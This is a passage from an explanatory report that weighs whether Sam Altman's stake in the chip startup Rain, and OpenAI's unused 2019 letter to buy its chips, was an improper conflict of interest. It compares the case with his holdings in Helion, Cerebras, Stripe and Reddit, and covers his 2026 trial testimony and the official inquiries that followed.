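The letter may never have reached the board, since a nonbinding letter commits no money and executives can often sign one without asking the directors. A director could then have seen Rain on a list of Altman's holdings without knowing that OpenAI planned to buy from it. To disclose the conflict properly, Altman would have had to tell the directors about both the shares and the letter.

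In documents it gave investors, Rain cited both Altman's personal investment and the letter, according to AIPressRoom's copy of WIRED's article, *OpenAI Committed to Buying $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup*. This makes a deliberate cover-up by Altman a little less likely, because he could hardly expect OpenAI's directors never to hear about a connection that Rain was using to raise money. But the documents date from 2022 or later, and telling Rain's investors then would not make up for any failure to tell OpenAI's board in 2019.

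Altman testified that he recuses himself from deals between OpenAI and companies in which he has an interest (related-party transactions) and lets the boards decide (Lopatto, 2026, The Verge). When Molo pressed him to define recusal, he said it covered only the decision whether to go ahead with a deal and the final approval of its terms, according to GeekWire.

That is a narrow definition. In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to his testimony, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He still described himself as "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement in 2024.

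By the same standard, Altman could have suggested Rain to OpenAI, introduced Rain's founders to OpenAI's engineers and praised the technology, and still have counted as recused if somebody else signed the letter. So even proof that he formally recused himself in 2019 would not satisfy critics who think he shouldn't have promoted the deal.

He also testified that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and blamed misunderstandings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). This denies intent, but Altman could have neglected to mention Rain without meaning to deceive anyone, and the directors would have been just as uninformed.

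The best evidence would be Altman's conflict disclosures for 2018 and 2019, along with any minutes or emails about the letter. The House Oversight Committee's request covers the audit committee and the conflict policies but not individual disclosures, so the committee may not obtain these records even if OpenAI fully complies. The old policies would show whether Altman had to report a stake like the one in Rain, but probably not whether he did.

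A sworn answer from someone who was a director in 2019 would be nearly as good. D'Angelo's would be especially useful because he voted to fire Altman and later supported him, so neither side could easily dismiss his answer. Toner couldn't settle the matter from memory because she joined in 2021.

### Whether Altman gained or OpenAI lost

Rain's investor documents strengthen the argument that an unused letter could still be valuable. According to AIPressRoom, they put Rain's total funding at $33 million as of April 2022 and its value at $90 million before the new investment. Rain had no chips to sell, yet the possible order from OpenAI was worth more than half that valuation.

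How much the letter contributed to the $90 million is unknown. The order would have brought in revenue, not pure profit, and The Information reported that the purchase depended on a successful trial of the chips. An investor who knew about this condition should have discounted the $51 million heavily. The published accounts don't establish whether Rain told its investors about the condition, which matters a good deal for the critics' argument.

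The pilot condition is good evidence that the letter exposed OpenAI to very little risk. OpenAI could see whether the chips worked before paying for any, as a careful buyer would with an unproven supplier.

In November 2024, five years after the letter, Altman was still helping Rain by pitching it to OpenAI's investors, according to an unnamed source in the New York Post's *Sam Altman seeks backers for AI chipmaker to challenge Nvidia*. Rain wanted to raise $150 million at a valuation of roughly $600 million, and the source said Altman had introduced it "to all his investors" for the round. OpenAI declined to comment.

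Rain was worth about $115 million after the 2022 round, based on the earlier valuation plus the $25 million raised. The new price would have been around five times as high. Altman's shares would also have risen in value, but less than fivefold if Rain had issued more stock in the meantime.

These introductions are arguably a more serious conflict than the letter. They cost OpenAI no money, but investors who hope to join its next funding round have reason to please its chief executive. Altman may simply have believed in Rain, and startup investors routinely introduce companies to one another. Still, he was approaching people whose goodwill he also needed for OpenAI, about a year after the press revealed his stake in Rain. It would be useful to know whether the audit committee approved the introductions.

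Despite the pitch, Rain had trouble raising money in February 2025 and began looking for a buyer for the company, its technology or its staff, according to *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* (Palazzolo, 2026). Rain talked to OpenAI employees including Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, who said he did not want Rain's intellectual property but might be interested in its people. Rain's executives then had to rank every employee in a spreadsheet and list each person's strengths and weaknesses.

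OpenAI did not pursue the hires, and Rain laid off nearly all its employees in June 2025. A few months later, OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents after all, but Palazzolo could not learn the price. OpenAI did not buy the company, so any list of its acquisitions that includes Rain is wrong.

This history helps Altman's defenders. His investment probably ended up worth little or nothing, unless he sold shares before the collapse. Ho's refusal also suggests that OpenAI's hardware staff felt able to turn down a company their chief executive had backed. But Ho refused in 2025, when OpenAI had a hardware chief to make the judgement, so the refusal is weaker evidence of how OpenAI assessed Rain in 2019.

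Critics can answer that a conflict of interest doesn't disappear because the investment fails. Altman had something to gain in 2019, when nobody knew how Rain would turn out. Critics can also ask why OpenAI bought patents it had said it didn't want. A plausible innocent explanation is that a defunct company's patents may be cheap, and a company working on hardware might buy them to keep others from suing over them.

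The only known payment from OpenAI to Rain was for Rain's patents. A failed company normally pays its lenders before its shareholders, so Altman would probably have received nothing if the price was low, but could have recovered some of his money if it was high. Knowing the price and who received the money would settle this part of the dispute.

On present evidence, OpenAI seems to have lost little, if anything, and Altman probably made little or no lasting profit. The critics' financial argument therefore depends on what he stood to gain while Rain was still raising funds.

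### Altman's other companies

*The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports Altman's estimate that he and his venture funds had invested in more than 400 companies. It values the holdings he controlled at no less than $2.8 billion. With so many investments in technology startups, some of the companies were bound to do business with OpenAI even if he never intervened. That is a fair defence of any single overlap, but it also means OpenAI needed a reliable way of detecting such overlaps.

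Taylor told the Journal that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". He added that the audit committee was "fully independent", Quartz reported. He was vouching for the new board's procedures, which did not exist when OpenAI signed the Rain letter.

At trial in May 2026, Molo presented a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters reported that Altman's stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Rain was not on the list. It included Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then, so it was not limited to current holdings. Rain may have been left off because an unused letter and a few patents didn't count as business. But Musk's lawyers had good reason to present as many conflicts as they could, so the omission suggests they did not think Rain was important.

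The table compares Rain with four companies on the list.

| Company | Altman's interest | Dealings with OpenAI | What is known of his role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | More than $1 million invested in 2018 | Unused $51 million letter; later sale of some patents | Unknown |
| Helion (fusion power) | About a third of the company, worth roughly $1.7 billion at the end of 2025 | Agreements on future electricity; no power received by May 2026 | Recommended the company to OpenAI's board; says he stayed out of the decision and final terms |
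| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | Molo questioned him about it, but his role is unclear |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Business deals of unreported size | Unclear |
| Reddit (social media) | 7.6% in June 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal | Took part in negotiations; says the board approved the final terms |

Reddit is the clearest example of how a deal with OpenAI can benefit Altman as a shareholder. Its stock rose 10% after the companies announced their partnership in May 2024, and Jin and colleagues calculated that the rise added $69 million to the value of his stake. Rain's shares had no public price, so nobody can make the same calculation for the 2019 letter.

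OpenAI said at the time that Altman had not led the Reddit talks. Molo suggested to Altman that he had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading them. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, according to GeekWire. He told the court that others were in the room with him and called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", Reuters reported.

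Most people would not say that someone who helps negotiate a deal has recused himself. But if the board knew about Altman's shares and asked him to take part anyway, it knowingly accepted the conflict. That is much better than the directors not being told. There is no comparable account of what the board decided about Rain.

Helion resembles Rain most closely, because it too had nothing to deliver when OpenAI agreed to a possible purchase. Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of around $35 billion, according to Business Today. His stake of about a third would have been worth more than $11 billion on paper. While SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman also asked it to back Helion, much as he reportedly pitched Rain to OpenAI's investors.

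OpenAI refused to make the investment but obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, according to a summary of the Journal's reporting by the e-commerce blog Shopifreaks (2026). Helion has used that agreement to attract other investors. Critics suspect Rain used its letter the same way, on a far smaller scale.

The refusal shows that OpenAI could say no to Altman, but formal recusal had not removed the pressure on his staff, because people who work for a chief executive know what he wants even when he doesn't cast the final vote. According to reporting quoted by the House Oversight Committee, some employees avoided an internal discussion channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

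OpenAI's deal with Cerebras gives more support to the defence. It was nearly 200 times the size of the Rain letter, but even if it had doubled the value of Altman's stake in Cerebras, he would have gained only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes estimated for him. Personal profit is therefore an unlikely motive for either the Cerebras deal or the Rain letter.

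Stripe is harder for either side to use as evidence. Altman has a large stake in it, but Stripe was already one of the most valuable American startups, so OpenAI's business probably affects its value much less than a promised order could affect a young company like Rain.

Rain is therefore a fairly typical case, since OpenAI's backing could raise the value of something Altman owned, but unusually little money was involved and unusually little is known about his role. According to GeekWire, Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing, so he can't easily avoid conflicts with suppliers like Rain and Helion by staying out of those areas.

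### Why the verdict left the conflict question open

Musk's complaint accused Altman of steering OpenAI towards deals with companies in which he held a stake, according to the Los Angeles Times reporter Wieder in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. KTVU reported that on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It therefore did not have to decide whether the accusation was true.

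Musk had by law two to three years to bring his claims, and a claim brought later fails even if every accusation in it is correct. Jurors could therefore have agreed on the verdict whatever they thought of Altman's conduct. The verdict protected Altman from the remedies Musk wanted, including his removal, but did not settle whether his investments were proper.

The trial still produced useful evidence because Altman had to answer questions about his holdings under oath. Molo's accusations, including the phrase "obvious conflict," prove nothing by themselves because, as the judge reminded jurors, lawyers' questions and statements are not facts. Musk said he would appeal, but a successful appeal would mainly revive the dispute over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, in which Rain played no visible part.

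### Official inquiries and the planned share offering

The day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, and the officials argued that this gave his finances "only limited alignment" with the company's performance (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*). The attorneys general also asked for more details about his firing. The SEC declined to comment.

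The argument about equity is a good one. A chief executive with a large stake in his own company loses money when the company overpays a supplier, whereas Altman could gain from his share of the supplier while bearing little of the cost. OpenAI's decision not to give him equity was supposed to protect its mission, but it left his outside investments as his main source of wealth.

Politics may have influenced the timing of these inquiries. All ten attorneys general are Republicans, and James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, had supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency, as Wegmann and colleagues noted. That is a reason to be careful with the officials' conclusions, though their requests for documents are reasonable whatever their motives. The House committee gave OpenAI until 22 May 2026 to reply and does not appear to have published any findings since.

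OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed for a share offering and had not decided when to go ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The headline *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) is misleading because the public cannot read a confidential filing. OpenAI does not appear to have released a public version by early December 2026.

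A public filing would normally list significant recent deals between OpenAI and companies its executives have an interest in. It could clarify Altman's role in the Helion and Cerebras agreements, and might give the price of Rain's patents if OpenAI considered the purchase large enough to report. But these lists usually go back only a few years, so the filing probably wouldn't cover the 2019 letter.
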